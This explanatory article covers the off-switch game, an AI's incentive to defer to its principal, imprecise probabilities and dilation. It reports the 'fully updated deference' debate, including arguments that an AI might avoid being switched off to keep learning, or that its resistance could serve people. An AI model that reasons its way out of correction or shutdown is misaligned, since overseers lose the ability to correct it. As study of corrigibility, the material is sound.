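# Can further evidence make an AI less certain about what its principal wants?

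## Why uncertainty gives an AI a reason to defer, and how beliefs can be imprecise

An AI agent rarely knows everything that its principal, the person or group it acts for, wants. A booking assistant may have its user's budget and past trips on file and still have little idea whether the user would like a particular hotel at a given price. Some AI safety researchers consider this uncertainty useful, because it gives the agent a reason to show the principal a plan before acting and to accept a veto. An agent that is already sure whether the plan would suit the principal has no such reason. Learning usually makes agents surer, so the reason to ask tends to fade.

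Whether the reason to defer must fade depends on what the agent's beliefs are like. The usual account represents them with a single probability function. A second tradition, in statistics and philosophy, uses a set of probability functions, which allows an observation to leave the agent less certain about some question whatever the result. If beliefs about a principal's wishes can behave this way, more evidence might preserve the reason to defer. It might also undermine that reason, since an agent that expects only to become more confused has little reason to look for answers. Judging between these possibilities requires a model of deference and a theory of imprecise belief.

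### The off-switch game

The model comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. It has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's aim is to maximise the human's utility, but it does not know how much utility the human would get from a certain action. Call that unknown amount U. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human. The payoff is U.
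- It can do nothing, which in the model means switching itself off. The payoff is 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The human then lets the action go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

The deference incentive, Δ, is the expected value of deferring minus that of the best option the robot could take alone:

Δ = E[value of deferring] − max(E[U], 0)

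Here E stands for an average weighted by the robot's own probabilities. Now suppose the human decides rationally, approving the action when U is zero or more and stopping it when U is negative. Compared with acting at once, deferring then gives the same result whenever the action is good and saves the loss whenever it is bad. Compared with doing nothing, it gives the same result whenever the action is bad and adds the gain whenever it is good. The incentive is the smaller of these two advantages:

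Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U given U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U given U < 0] )

Neither quantity can be negative, so Δ cannot be negative either. This gives the first half of the theorem, that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. The second half is that deferring is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, because both quantities are then positive. Even a robot that is 99.9% sure of its plan does slightly better by asking, because the model has no penalty for asking and the human catches the rare mistake.

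Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, gives a worked example in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot called Robbie is deciding whether to book Harriet into an expensive hotel. Robbie thinks the net value to Harriet could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. The average is 10, so booking without asking is worth 10 and beats doing nothing. If Robbie asks first, there is a 40% chance that Harriet refuses, which is worth 0, and a 60% chance that she agrees, in which case the value is between 0 and 60 and averages 30. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. The formula gives the same result from the loss avoided, since a 40% chance of a loss averaging 20 is 0.4 × 20 = 8.

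Robbie gains much less from deferring when he is more confident. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) changes the range to −10 to 90, which makes Robbie 90% sure that Harriet would like the hotel. Booking outright is now worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The incentive to defer is still positive, as the theorem requires, but it has shrunk from 8 to 0.5.

An incentive that small is easy to outweigh. Russell considers a penalty for taking up Harriet's time, and any penalty above 0.5 would make booking without asking the better option in the second hotel case. Human error has a similar effect. Neth supposes that Harriet's answer has some small probability of being wrong, because of a noisy line or because people misreport what they want. An error rate of about 1.2% is enough to make Robbie do better by booking without asking in the second case. At any error rate above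 zero, a sufficiently confident Robbie would not ask.

What makes the off switch worth keeping, then, is the link between the human's decision and U. Suppose Harriet tossed a fair coin instead of thinking about the hotel. In the first case deferring would be worth half of 10, and Robbie should just book. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch-off to a lightning strike, and they work out the cases in between. They assume that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the human approves good actions more often than bad ones without being fully reliable. In that setting

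Δ = σ² × (average responsiveness of approval to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and the human has better judgement. The second is the loss when the human overrules the robot at random. The paper's example of a negative Δ is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has poor judgement, so the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

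Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants, and they varied how uncertain the robot remained afterwards. Inflating the uncertainty raised Δ but lowered the value the robot produced, which was highest when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore have a reason not to make a robot more doubtful than its evidence justifies. Since justified doubt would not bring this loss, it is worth asking whether evidence can ever increase a robot's doubt.

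### A plan worth plus or minus one

A simpler version of the game will serve for the rest of the discussion. A plan is worth +1 if the principal wants it and −1 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0. Let q be the AI's probability that the principal wants the plan. Acting alone is worth q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. If the principal decides correctly, deferring is worth q, since the plan goes ahead only when the principal wants it. Subtracting the better of 2q − 1 and 0 from q leaves

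Δ = min(q, 1 − q).

| q | Acting alone | Deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The incentive to defer is greatest at even odds and falls linearly on either side. If the principal gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the truth, deferring is worth q − e, and Δ becomes min(q, 1 − q) − e. The AI should therefore defer only when its chance of being wrong about the plan exceeds the principal's chance of answering wrongly.

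The number q is the only part of the AI's beliefs that this formula uses. Two assistants could both have q = 0.5 for different reasons. One has records of a thousand similar requests, half of which the principal approved. The other has no information and has settled on 0.5 because nothing favours either answer. Their incentives are identical, but most people would say that they are in very different positions.

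### Beliefs without a single probability

*Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) discusses the same contrast with coins. One person has watched a hundred tosses of a coin, about half of them heads. Another is about to toss a coin of unknown bias. A single probability of one half describes both people's belief in heads, so it cannot show how much evidence supports each belief. Defenders of single probabilities reply that one more toss would barely change the first person's probability but would change the second's a good deal. That is true, but as the article points out, it does not explain why someone might prefer to bet on the familiar coin. It also does not affect Δ, which depends on the current q.

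The alternative is to represent belief by a credal set, a set of probability functions, one for each opinion the evidence leaves open. A common picture is a committee whose members each hold one of these functions. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. (Strictly, these are limits that the members' values may approach without reaching, but the difference doesn't matter here.) A precise belief is the special case with only one member.

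An example is the economist Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Every member of the credal set assigns red a probability of 1/3. The probabilities for blue range from 0, if there are no blue marbles, to 2/3, if there are no yellow ones, and the same range applies to yellow. Uncertainty without a single given probability is called ambiguity. In every member, the probabilities of blue and yellow add up to exactly 2/3, so a member that assigns blue a high probability assigns yellow a low one. The two ranges alone don't capture this connection, and connections between events matter a great deal once new information comes in.

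Many people would rather bet on "red" than on "blue", and many of them would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability function can explain both preferences for someone who maximises expected winnings, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. A credal set can accommodate both as a dislike of ambiguity, since the chances of "red" and "not red" are known and those of "blue" and "not blue" are not. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, whose view the encyclopedia reports, suggest instead that people suspect whoever is offering the bet of having rigged it, and a single probability function can represent that suspicion.

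New information enters through conditioning, which replaces the probability of an event A by its probability given what the agent has observed:

P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

Robbie was conditioning when Harriet's approval narrowed the range from between −40 and 60 to between 0 and 60. An agent with a credal set conditions each member separately and drops any member that gave the observation zero probability. Suppose someone draws a marble from the urn and truthfully announces that it is not yellow. The marble must then be one of the thirty red ones or one of the unknown number of blue ones. A member that puts the number of blue marbles at zero now gives red a probability of 1, while a member that puts it at sixty gives red 30/90, or 1/3. Red began with a precise probability of 1/3 and now has an interval from 1/3 to 1.

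Nobody has made a mistake. The members disagreed about the mix of blue and yellow from the start, but that disagreement did not affect their beliefs about red until the announcement.

### Choosing with a credal set

A single probability function gives each option one expected utility, and the agent picks the option with the highest. With a credal set, each option has a range of expected utilities, and the ranges can overlap. Picking one member of the set and maximizing expected utility under it is unsatisfying, as an example from Troffaes (2018), *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, shows. A coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 28% and 70%. One option pays 4 on heads, another pays 4 on tails, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The bet on tails is best if the probability of heads is below 40%, the mixed bet is best between 40% and two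 thirds, and the bet on heads is best above that. The decision therefore depends on which probability the agent picks from the range, and the evidence doesn't support one pick over another.

The worst-case rule, or Γ-maximin, selects the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. Add to Troffaes's coin an option that pays a sure 2.35. The bets on heads and tails have worst cases of 1.12 and 1.20, and the mixed bet has a worst case of 2.28, so the rule selects the sure option. This may seem too cautious, since the mixed bet is better than the sure option whenever the probability of heads is above 35%, and the sure option is not the best of the four under any single probability. But the rule reproduces the choices people make with Ellsberg's urn. A prize of 1 on red has a worst case of 1/3, against 0 for blue, and a prize on "not red" has a worst case of 2/3, against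 1/3 for "not blue".

E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, permits an option if it maximises expected utility under at least one member of the credal set. The third rule, maximality, permits an option unless some single alternative has higher expected utility under every member. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives an example in which all three rules permit different sets of options. An event has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Option f pays 1 if the event happens, option g pays 1 if it does not, and option h pays 0.4 either way.

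- The worst-case rule chooses h, because 0.4 is more than the 0.25 that f and g are each worth at their worst.
- E-admissibility permits f and g and rules out h. Whatever the probability of the event, at least one of f and g is worth 0.5 or more.
- Maximality permits all three. No single alternative beats h throughout, since f is worth less than 0.4 at one end of the range and g is worth less at the other.

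So the worst-case rule selects h, the option that E-admissibility rules out. This disagreement depends partly on which options are available. If the agent may also toss a fair coin to decide between f and g, the coin toss is worth 0.5 under every member of the credal set. That is better than h under every member, so maximality now rules out h, and the worst-case rule selects the coin toss instead. More generally, every E-admissible option is also maximal. Schervish and colleagues restate a theorem of the statistician Peter Walley that E-admissibility and maximality agree if the agent can mix its options freely and the credal set is convex and includes its boundary. All three rules reduce to maximising expected utility when the set has a single member.

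E-admissibility and maximality often permit several options, so an agent needs a further rule to choose between them. Levi's theory adds further tests, including one for security against bad outcomes. The worst-case rule rarely has this problem, but it can go wrong over a series of choices. The encyclopedia discusses a case that Adam Elga made well known. An agent is offered two bets, one after the other, on a single toss of a coin whose bias is completely unknown. The first bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second reverses these payoffs. Each bet has a worst case of −10, so an agent that applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately refuses both, even though taking both would guarantee a gain of 5. An agent that compared whole plans at the start would accept both bets.

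Elga argued that imprecise beliefs are irrational because no decision rule for them could forbid refusing both bets. Other philosophers found rules that do, and Elga conceded the point. But how an agent with imprecise beliefs behaves still depends on its decision rule, and on whether it applies the rule to each step or to the plan as a whole. This matters for deference because asking the principal and then acting on the answer is a two-step plan. The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot maximises a single expected utility, and Neth lists imprecise beliefs among the reasons a real agent might not do so.

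Dilation occurs when every possible result of an observation widens the interval between an event's lower and upper probability. Ellsberg's urn does not meet this definition, because only one of the two possible announcements widened the interval for red. The other, "yellow", would have taken red's probability to exactly 0.

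## What an AI with precise beliefs should expect from more evidence

A surprising observation can leave an AI with precise beliefs less certain than it was. But if the AI averages over the possible results before looking, using its own probabilities, it will expect its uncertainty to stay the same or fall. Ordinary doubt about a principal's wishes therefore tends to disappear as evidence accumulates, and AI safety researchers disagree about what happens to the AI's deference once that doubt is gone.

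### One result and the average result

Suppose an AI assigns a probability of q = 0.9 to its principal wanting a plan. Let W be 1 if the principal wants it and 0 if not. The variance of W, a standard measure of uncertainty, is q(1 − q), which is 0.09 here and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when q = 0.5. The AI now checks how the principal reacted to a similar plan. This test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the principal wants the current plan.

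A negative result can come about in two ways. The principal may want the plan and the test may be wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Or the principal may not want it and the test may be right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. So a negative result has a probability of 0.18, and it moves q to 0.5 and the variance to 0.25. A positive result has a probability of 0.82. It moves q to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988, and the variance to about 0.012. The AI's expected variance after the test is

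0.18 × 0.25 + 0.82 × 0.012 ≈ 0.055.

The surprising result nearly triples the variance, yet the average falls from 0.09 to 0.055. This is a case of the law of total variance. Write q′ for the AI's probability after the result. The average of q′ is q, because "wanted and positive" and "wanted and negative" together make up "wanted". The variance that remains is q′ − q′², so its average is q − E[q′²]. Since E[q′²] equals q² plus the variance of q′,

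E[remaining variance] = q(1 − q) − Var(q′).

In the example, Var(q′) is about 0.035, and 0.09 − 0.035 gives 0.055 again. Var(q′) is never negative, so the expected remaining variance never exceeds the initial variance, and the two are equal only if no result would change q. So no test can raise the variance under every possible result, since the average would then rise too. Dilation therefore has no counterpart here for an AI with one probability function. The same holds for entropy, another common measure of uncertainty. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) lists among entropy's basic properties that information lowers expected entropy unless it is independent of the question.

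All these averages use the AI's own probabilities, and other people may reasonably expect something else. A principal who knows that the plan is unwanted gives the negative result a 90% chance. Under the principal's probabilities, the AI's expected variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.23. An overconfident AI will often become less certain as it learns, but it can't predict this beforehand.

### What the evidence does to the incentive to defer

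The deference incentive in the running example is Δ = min(q, 1 − q). If the principal decides correctly, Δ is the best expected payoff from choosing after learning the truth minus the best expected payoff from choosing now, which is also the most that any further evidence could be worth to the AI. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* takes the general form of this quantity from the economists Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica. Every quantity of this form is concave in the probabilities, so its average over the possible results of new evidence can't exceed its present value. An AI with precise beliefs therefore cannot expect evidence to strengthen its reason to defer.

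Evidence need not weaken that reason either. The 90% test leaves the expected Δ unchanged at 0.10 (0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.012). Neither result would make the AI better off dropping the plan on its own, so the test doesn't improve the choice it would make alone. A test that is right 95% of the time would improve that choice, because a negative result would lower q to 0.32 and the AI would drop the plan. This test would reduce the expected Δ to 0.05, because the expected value of acting alone would rise from 0.80 to 0.85 while the expected value of deferring stayed at 0.90.

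Repeating the weaker test eventually has the same effect. The figures below assume that errors in different tests are independent.

| Number of 90% tests | Expected variance | Expected Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

If the principal answers wrongly 1% of the time, the AI no longer has a reason to ask after two positive results in a row, because its own chance of being wrong is then only about 0.14%.

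### Learning in the long run

Two classic theorems describe where this process leads. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved the first, which shows that under certain conditions the agent's probabilities concentrate around the truth with probability 1 as observations accumulate. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives three main conditions, along with some technical ones. The truth must be drawn from the agent's prior, the probabilities it starts with. The observations must be independent draws from a distribution that depends on the truth. The truth must also be identifiable, which means that two different truths never produce the same distribution of observations. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) restates the theorem and adds that the remaining variance of any quantity of finite variance goes to zero.

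The running example meets these conditions. Each positive result multiplies the odds that the principal wants the plan by nine, and each negative result divides them by nine. If the principal does want the plan, positive results outnumber negative ones in the long run. The odds climb from 9:1 to 81:1 to 729:1, and Δ falls from 0.1 to 0.012 to 0.0014. If the principal doesn't want the plan, q and Δ both approach zero.

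The theorem's weak point is the phrase "with probability 1", because that probability comes from the agent's own prior. An agent that starts out certain of one answer satisfies the theorem and never learns any other. Miller thinks this objection is partly misguided, because a prior spread over a finite number of unknown quantities leaves only a negligible set of truths that the agent might fail to learn. He agrees that the set can be very large when there are infinitely many unknowns. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) reports that examples of such failures persuaded many statisticians that Bayesian methods were unfit for those problems, but argues that the examples show only that the prior must meet a stronger condition. A model of everything a person might want could easily have infinitely many unknowns.

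David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the second theorem in 1962. It concerns two agents who start with different probabilities and watch the same stream of data. Suppose the second agent gives positive probability to every event that the first considers possible. Then the first agent is certain that their forecasts will merge: the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. For both agents to be certain of this, each must consider possible whatever the other does. The data need not be independent. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* illustrates the result with a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects 89%. After 600 simulated tosses of a coin with a 65% chance of heads, their forecasts for the next toss are about one percentage point apart. Their largest disagreement about any future event has fallen from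 0.99 to 0.23. (Strictly, the theorem covers coins whose bias comes from one of the two priors, and a related theorem covers a coin with a fixed bias.)

*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition on what the agents consider possible is essentially necessary, and QuantEcon gives a case without it in which the largest disagreement stays at 1 forever. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the Bayesian reading of the theorem is about what one forecaster *believes*, which is that the two sets of forecasts will converge.

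Merging also concerns only events that the agents can observe. Two AIs could come to agree on everything a principal will ever do while still disagreeing about what the principal wants. Doob's theorem does reach the hidden cause, but only if that cause is identifiable. (Both theorems are about single probability functions. A credal set raises the further question of whether its members converge together.)

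An AI that has correctly learned what its principal wants loses nothing when it stops deferring, because it now does what the principal would have chosen. Stopping is dangerous if the AI has quit learning while it is still wrong about what the principal wants.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. He is criticizing the proposal that Russell and colleagues developed at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, in which an AI pursues human preferences that it has to learn. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with an example and includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell.

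In the example, an AI thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch, which rules out blue. If the AI now bets on red paperclips or yellow staples, or splits its production between them, it can expect half of the best possible result. If it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue what they really want. At this point, deferring is better for the AI's target as long as people achieve more than half of the best result.

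Yudkowsky objects that the list of options is too short. The AI could also stay on, find out whether people prefer red paperclips or yellow staples, and then make whichever they prefer. If it is better at making them than people are, this beats every other option. An AI that expects to be in this position later also has a reason to avoid being switched off now. In the running example, this option gains the AI nothing, because the principal always decides correctly and the AI carries out the plan either way. The option matters when switching off the AI leaves the whole job to people and the AI expects them to do it less well.

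One might try to fix this by making the AI believe that it can't learn the answer from people. Yudkowsky replies that the AI has reason to let people choose only if their choices track its target, and in that case it can learn from those choices.

That leaves uncertainty that no observation can resolve. Let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be the candidate utility functions, and let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the AI's probabilities for them once it has all the evidence it can get. The AI values an option a at

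Ū(a) = p₁U₁(a) + p₂U₂(a) + p₃U₃(a).

The p's will no longer change, so Ū is a fixed function of a. The AI ranks its options as it would if it were sure that Ū was the right utility function, so its remaining doubt doesn't affect what it does. If Ū is far from what people want, the AI has the same reasons to resist correction as an AI with the wrong goal built in. (The averaging requires one probability for each candidate, which an AI with imprecise beliefs does not have.) In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent that treats its goal as settled, for which human override is a loss, from an uncertain agent, which prefers to defer under the conditions known from work on the off-switch game.

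Ivan Vendrov considers the argument weak. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI gives the true human utility function a probability of zero from the start. If the AI instead gives the true function some probability, it may be right that switching off would be worse by people's own standards, in which case its resistance serves them. It may also be wrong, but more capable AIs should make that kind of mistake less often. Vendrov concludes that the problems are instead a badly chosen prior and the competitive disadvantage of building AIs that keep well-calibrated beliefs. He concedes that reasoning with a broad enough prior might be intractable.

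The second half of his dilemma depends heavily on that prior. If the AI's assumptions about how wishes show up in behaviour are wrong, it will misread the evidence. Greater capability won't help, because the AI's reading is correct under those assumptions.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, agrees with Yudkowsky that uncertainty about utility does not keep an AI correctable once it has absorbed all the evidence. Someone therefore still has to write down a learning procedure that gives the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers hoped that a correctable AI would spare them that task, but Christiano thinks the argument shows that uncertainty cannot spare them it. He leaves open two possibilities. The AI may be far from having absorbed all the evidence, in which case uncertainty is useful until then. It might also learn directly, as a narrower task, that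 people want to be able to correct it.

In the 2022 exchange, Russell himself replies that an AI should start from a weak prior that rules out very little and converge gradually. Meanwhile, it will act cautiously, ask permission and observe. It could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. Yudkowsky answers that the AI stops learning when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, not when it becomes certain, and that it can foresee that moment. This can happen early. In the table above, further evidence is worth less than 0.01 on average after four tests.

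Russell also argues that it would be good enough for the prior to include a utility function close to the true one. Suppose it excludes the true function but includes one that is 0.1% off, meaning that an AI maximising it gives people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had. People would probably still do far better than they could unaided. This follows from how Russell defines closeness, but an AI that learns from examples may get close in a different sense. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study value functions that agree with the human one in almost every state of the world. In one of their examples, an AI controls a railway junction with four possible settings. It agrees with the humans on three but gives the top score to the fourth, which makes two trains crash, so a powerful optimiser chooses the fourth. For a world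 that varies continuously, they prove that any standard of average agreement short of perfection still allows some functions of this kind. They do not show that training would produce one, and they describe the function in their proof as not particularly natural.

According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that it can no longer correct. That depends on how well the conditions of the convergence theorems hold when the data are human choices.

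### Wishes that behaviour does not reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, the scores a person is assumed to maximise, from what that person does, but different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a result that Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002. Given any reward function that fits the behaviour, one can construct another by assigning each situation an arbitrary bonus. The new reward for each action is the old one plus the discounted bonus of the situation it leads to, minus the bonus of the situation the person is leaving. The bonuses cancel from one step to the next, so the person's choices stay the same and an AI cannot use any record of them to distinguish the two reward functions. This does little harm while circumstances stay as they were, since the same actions are best under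 both functions, but in new circumstances the best actions may differ.

The result assumes that the observer already knows the person's beliefs and patience. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews why choices alone are not enough to determine preferences, beliefs and patience together. Someone who always takes the train may dislike flying or may wrongly believe that no flight serves the route. An AI that starts at q = 0.5 on booking a flight will stay at 0.5 however many train journeys it sees. Because it learns nothing from them, its Δ also stays at 0.5 and it still has the same reason to defer. Asking the principal once would resolve the uncertainty, and the AI would then have no reason to ask about flights again.

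*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning what they like. It first assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then work out the person's favourite option but, in general, nothing else. This is because someone who picks the first option every time might value it above the rest or might value all the options equally. An AI with such a record of someone's hotel bookings would know which hotel to book, but not which to choose if that one were full.

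Cross and colleagues get a better result by assuming that people choose worse options less often, in fixed proportion to how much worse they are, and that people's estimates of the options converge. The observer's average error then goes to zero, once a convention fixes the zero point of the scale. The extra information comes from people's mistakes, because they pick a near favourite by mistake more often than something they hate. But the observer has to know how mistakes relate to values, and Cross and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone does not reveal the preferences of an irrational agent.

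People also choose things because they lead to something else they value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a learner that overlooks this and treats human choices as showing what people value for its own sake. In its main example, even slightly confusing means with ends produces severe misalignment. Choices that depend on other people are also hard to interpret. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) proves that observing one fixed pair of strategies can leave an observer unable to find a reward function that reproduces the right responses, even approximately.

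### Hypotheses missing from the prior

A well-designed AI stays unsure when behaviour can't settle a question, but an AI whose prior leaves out the truth can become increasingly sure of something false. Suppose an AI treats each approval from its principal as independent evidence that is right 90% of the time, when in fact the principal approves everything unread. Starting from q = 0.5, three approvals take q to 0.999 and Δ to 0.001. The approvals carry no information, but no hypothesis in the AI's prior allows for that.

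Systems that learn a reward from people's stated preferences face a version of this problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as a mixture of what people find acceptable and some other feature that the preference data happen to favour. In its small example, training on this mixture makes people accept the results less often, even though the reward looked predictive during training.

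A designer or an AI may later think of the missing hypothesis. Suppose an assistant has reached q = 0.99 and then realises that the principal may be booking for somebody else. It gives this possibility a 20% chance and has no idea whether the other person would like the plan. Its new probability is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.89, and Δ rises from 0.01 to 0.11. This is consistent with the law of total variance, because the assistant enlarged its list of possibilities rather than conditioning on a result to which it had already assigned a probability.

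The assistant could have prepared for this by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but it would then have to judge how likely each observation is under a hypothesis with no content. Vendrov mentions a more thorough remedy, a prior that covers every possible computer program. This leaves out nothing computable, but he fears this kind of prior may be impossible to reason with in practice.

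### Wishes that change

Doob's theorem assumes a fixed truth, but people change their minds. If there is a 5% chance that the principal's attitude to a plan flips between one check and the next, an AI at q = 0.99 falls to 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.94, before it looks again. Even an AI that was completely certain would fall to 0.95. Δ is therefore at least 0.05 whenever the AI is about to act, and the AI always has a reason to ask as long as the principal's own error rate and the cost of asking are lower than that. Each observation still reduces the AI's uncertainty on average, but the uncertainty grows again between observations.

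This works only if the AI's model includes the change in what its principal wants. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), alignment methods tend to treat either a particular set of values or the user's currently inferred preferences as a fixed target. An AI built this way will become confident about what its principal used to want.

Allowing for change raises a harder problem that more observation won't settle: whether the AI should learn the wishes the principal had last year, has today or will have after using the AI for a while. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose moral preferences shifted over time. Some seem to have been working out their views as they made decisions, which would be a reason to follow their later choices. Other shifts may be ones an AI should ignore. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews a mathematical framework for preferences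 that an AI's actions can influence. In that framework, methods that learn from demonstrations favour people's early preferences, while methods that learn from people's ratings favour later ones, which the AI may already have shaped.

A cautious rule proposed with the framework is to accept only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing under all of the principal's preferences, past and future. In the running example, a plan the principal once wanted but no longer wants fails this test, and so does a plan the principal would want only later. In both cases the AI does nothing.

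## When every possible observation widens belief

An AI with a single probability function cannot expect an observation to leave it less certain, but an AI with a credal set may know in advance that it will become less certain whatever it observes. The standard example comes from a 1991 book by Peter Walley. *Demystifying Dilation*, by Pedersen and Wheeler, works through it in detail.

Someone tosses a fair coin twice. The first toss is an ordinary one, but the person performs the second in a way that may depend on how the first came out. An onlooker knows that each toss, taken by itself, has a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads, and knows nothing about the link between them. Let p be the probability that both tosses land heads. It can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and each value gives one member of the onlooker's credal set. Conditioning on the first toss gives

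P(second heads given first heads) = p ÷ 1/2 = 2p

P(second heads given first tails) = (1/2 − p) ÷ 1/2 = 1 − 2p.

As p varies, both expressions cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The onlooker's probability for heads on the second toss therefore starts at exactly 1/2 and widens to that whole range, whichever way the first toss lands.

| Assumed link | Second heads, before | After first heads | After first tails |
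|---|---|---|---|
| Second toss copies the first | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| No link | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second toss is the opposite of the first | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Each row satisfies the law of total variance. The members with the strongest assumptions about the link end up certain, and the one that assumes no link does not change. No member has become less certain, but they now disagree completely.

As with Ellsberg's urn, the disagreement was there from the start. The statistician Constantinos Goutis made this point in a comment on *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, by Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), who agreed that conditioning reveals the indeterminacy rather than creating it.

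### A message through an unreliable relay

The running example can have the same structure. Suppose the AI's probability that its principal wants the plan is exactly q = 1/2. It can't reach the principal, but an intermediary passes on a "yes" or a "no". The message is right with probability r, whether or not the principal wants the plan, and all the AI knows about r is that it lies between 0.2 and 0.8. An accuracy below one half may seem odd for a message, but it can easily happen. If the intermediary may have asked "Do you mind if we book it?" instead of "Shall we book it?", a "yes" could mean either thing. By the rule for conditioning,

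P(wanted given "yes") = ½r ÷ (½r + ½(1 − r)) = r

P(wanted given "no") = ½(1 − r) ÷ (½(1 − r) + ½r) = 1 − r.

As r runs from 0.2 to 0.8, 1 − r runs from 0.8 to 0.2. So q widens from exactly 1/2 to the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, whether the message is "yes" or "no". It also widens when the starting odds are uneven. If q starts at 0.9, either message takes it to an interval from about 0.69 to 0.97.

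If an AI with precise beliefs spread its probability evenly over the same range for r, its average for r would be 1/2, and q would stay at 1/2 after either message. It would in effect treat the message as uninformative. The AI with a credal set has no grounds for doing that, because the message may be quite informative and the AI doesn't know which way to read it.

Even a message that is certainly true can have this effect. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) discusses an old puzzle about three prisoners, A, B and C. One of them, chosen at random, will be paroled, and the other two will be executed. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names B. If B or C is to be paroled, the guard has only one name to give. If A is, the guard can give either name, and chooses B with a probability δ that A doesn't know.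 Before the guard answered, A's chance of parole was 1/3. Now it is δ/(1 + δ), which could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. By symmetry, A would have reached the same interval if the guard had named C.

Gong and Meng trace all their examples of dilation to a missing piece of knowledge about how the evidence and the question are related. They also show that the effect depends on the updating rule. Dempster's rule, an alternative to conditioning each member separately, raises A's chance to exactly 1/2 whichever name the guard gives. But this amounts to assuming that a guard free to choose would be certain to name B and also certain to name C. (Whether an agent ought to condition each member and accept the wider interval is a separate dispute.)

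### What dilation requires

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, made the first systematic study of when dilation occurs. Their theorems rely on a measure of how far two events A and B are from being independent under a given probability function:

d = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B).

Learning that B happened raises the probability of A if d is positive, lowers it if d is negative, and leaves it unchanged if d is zero.

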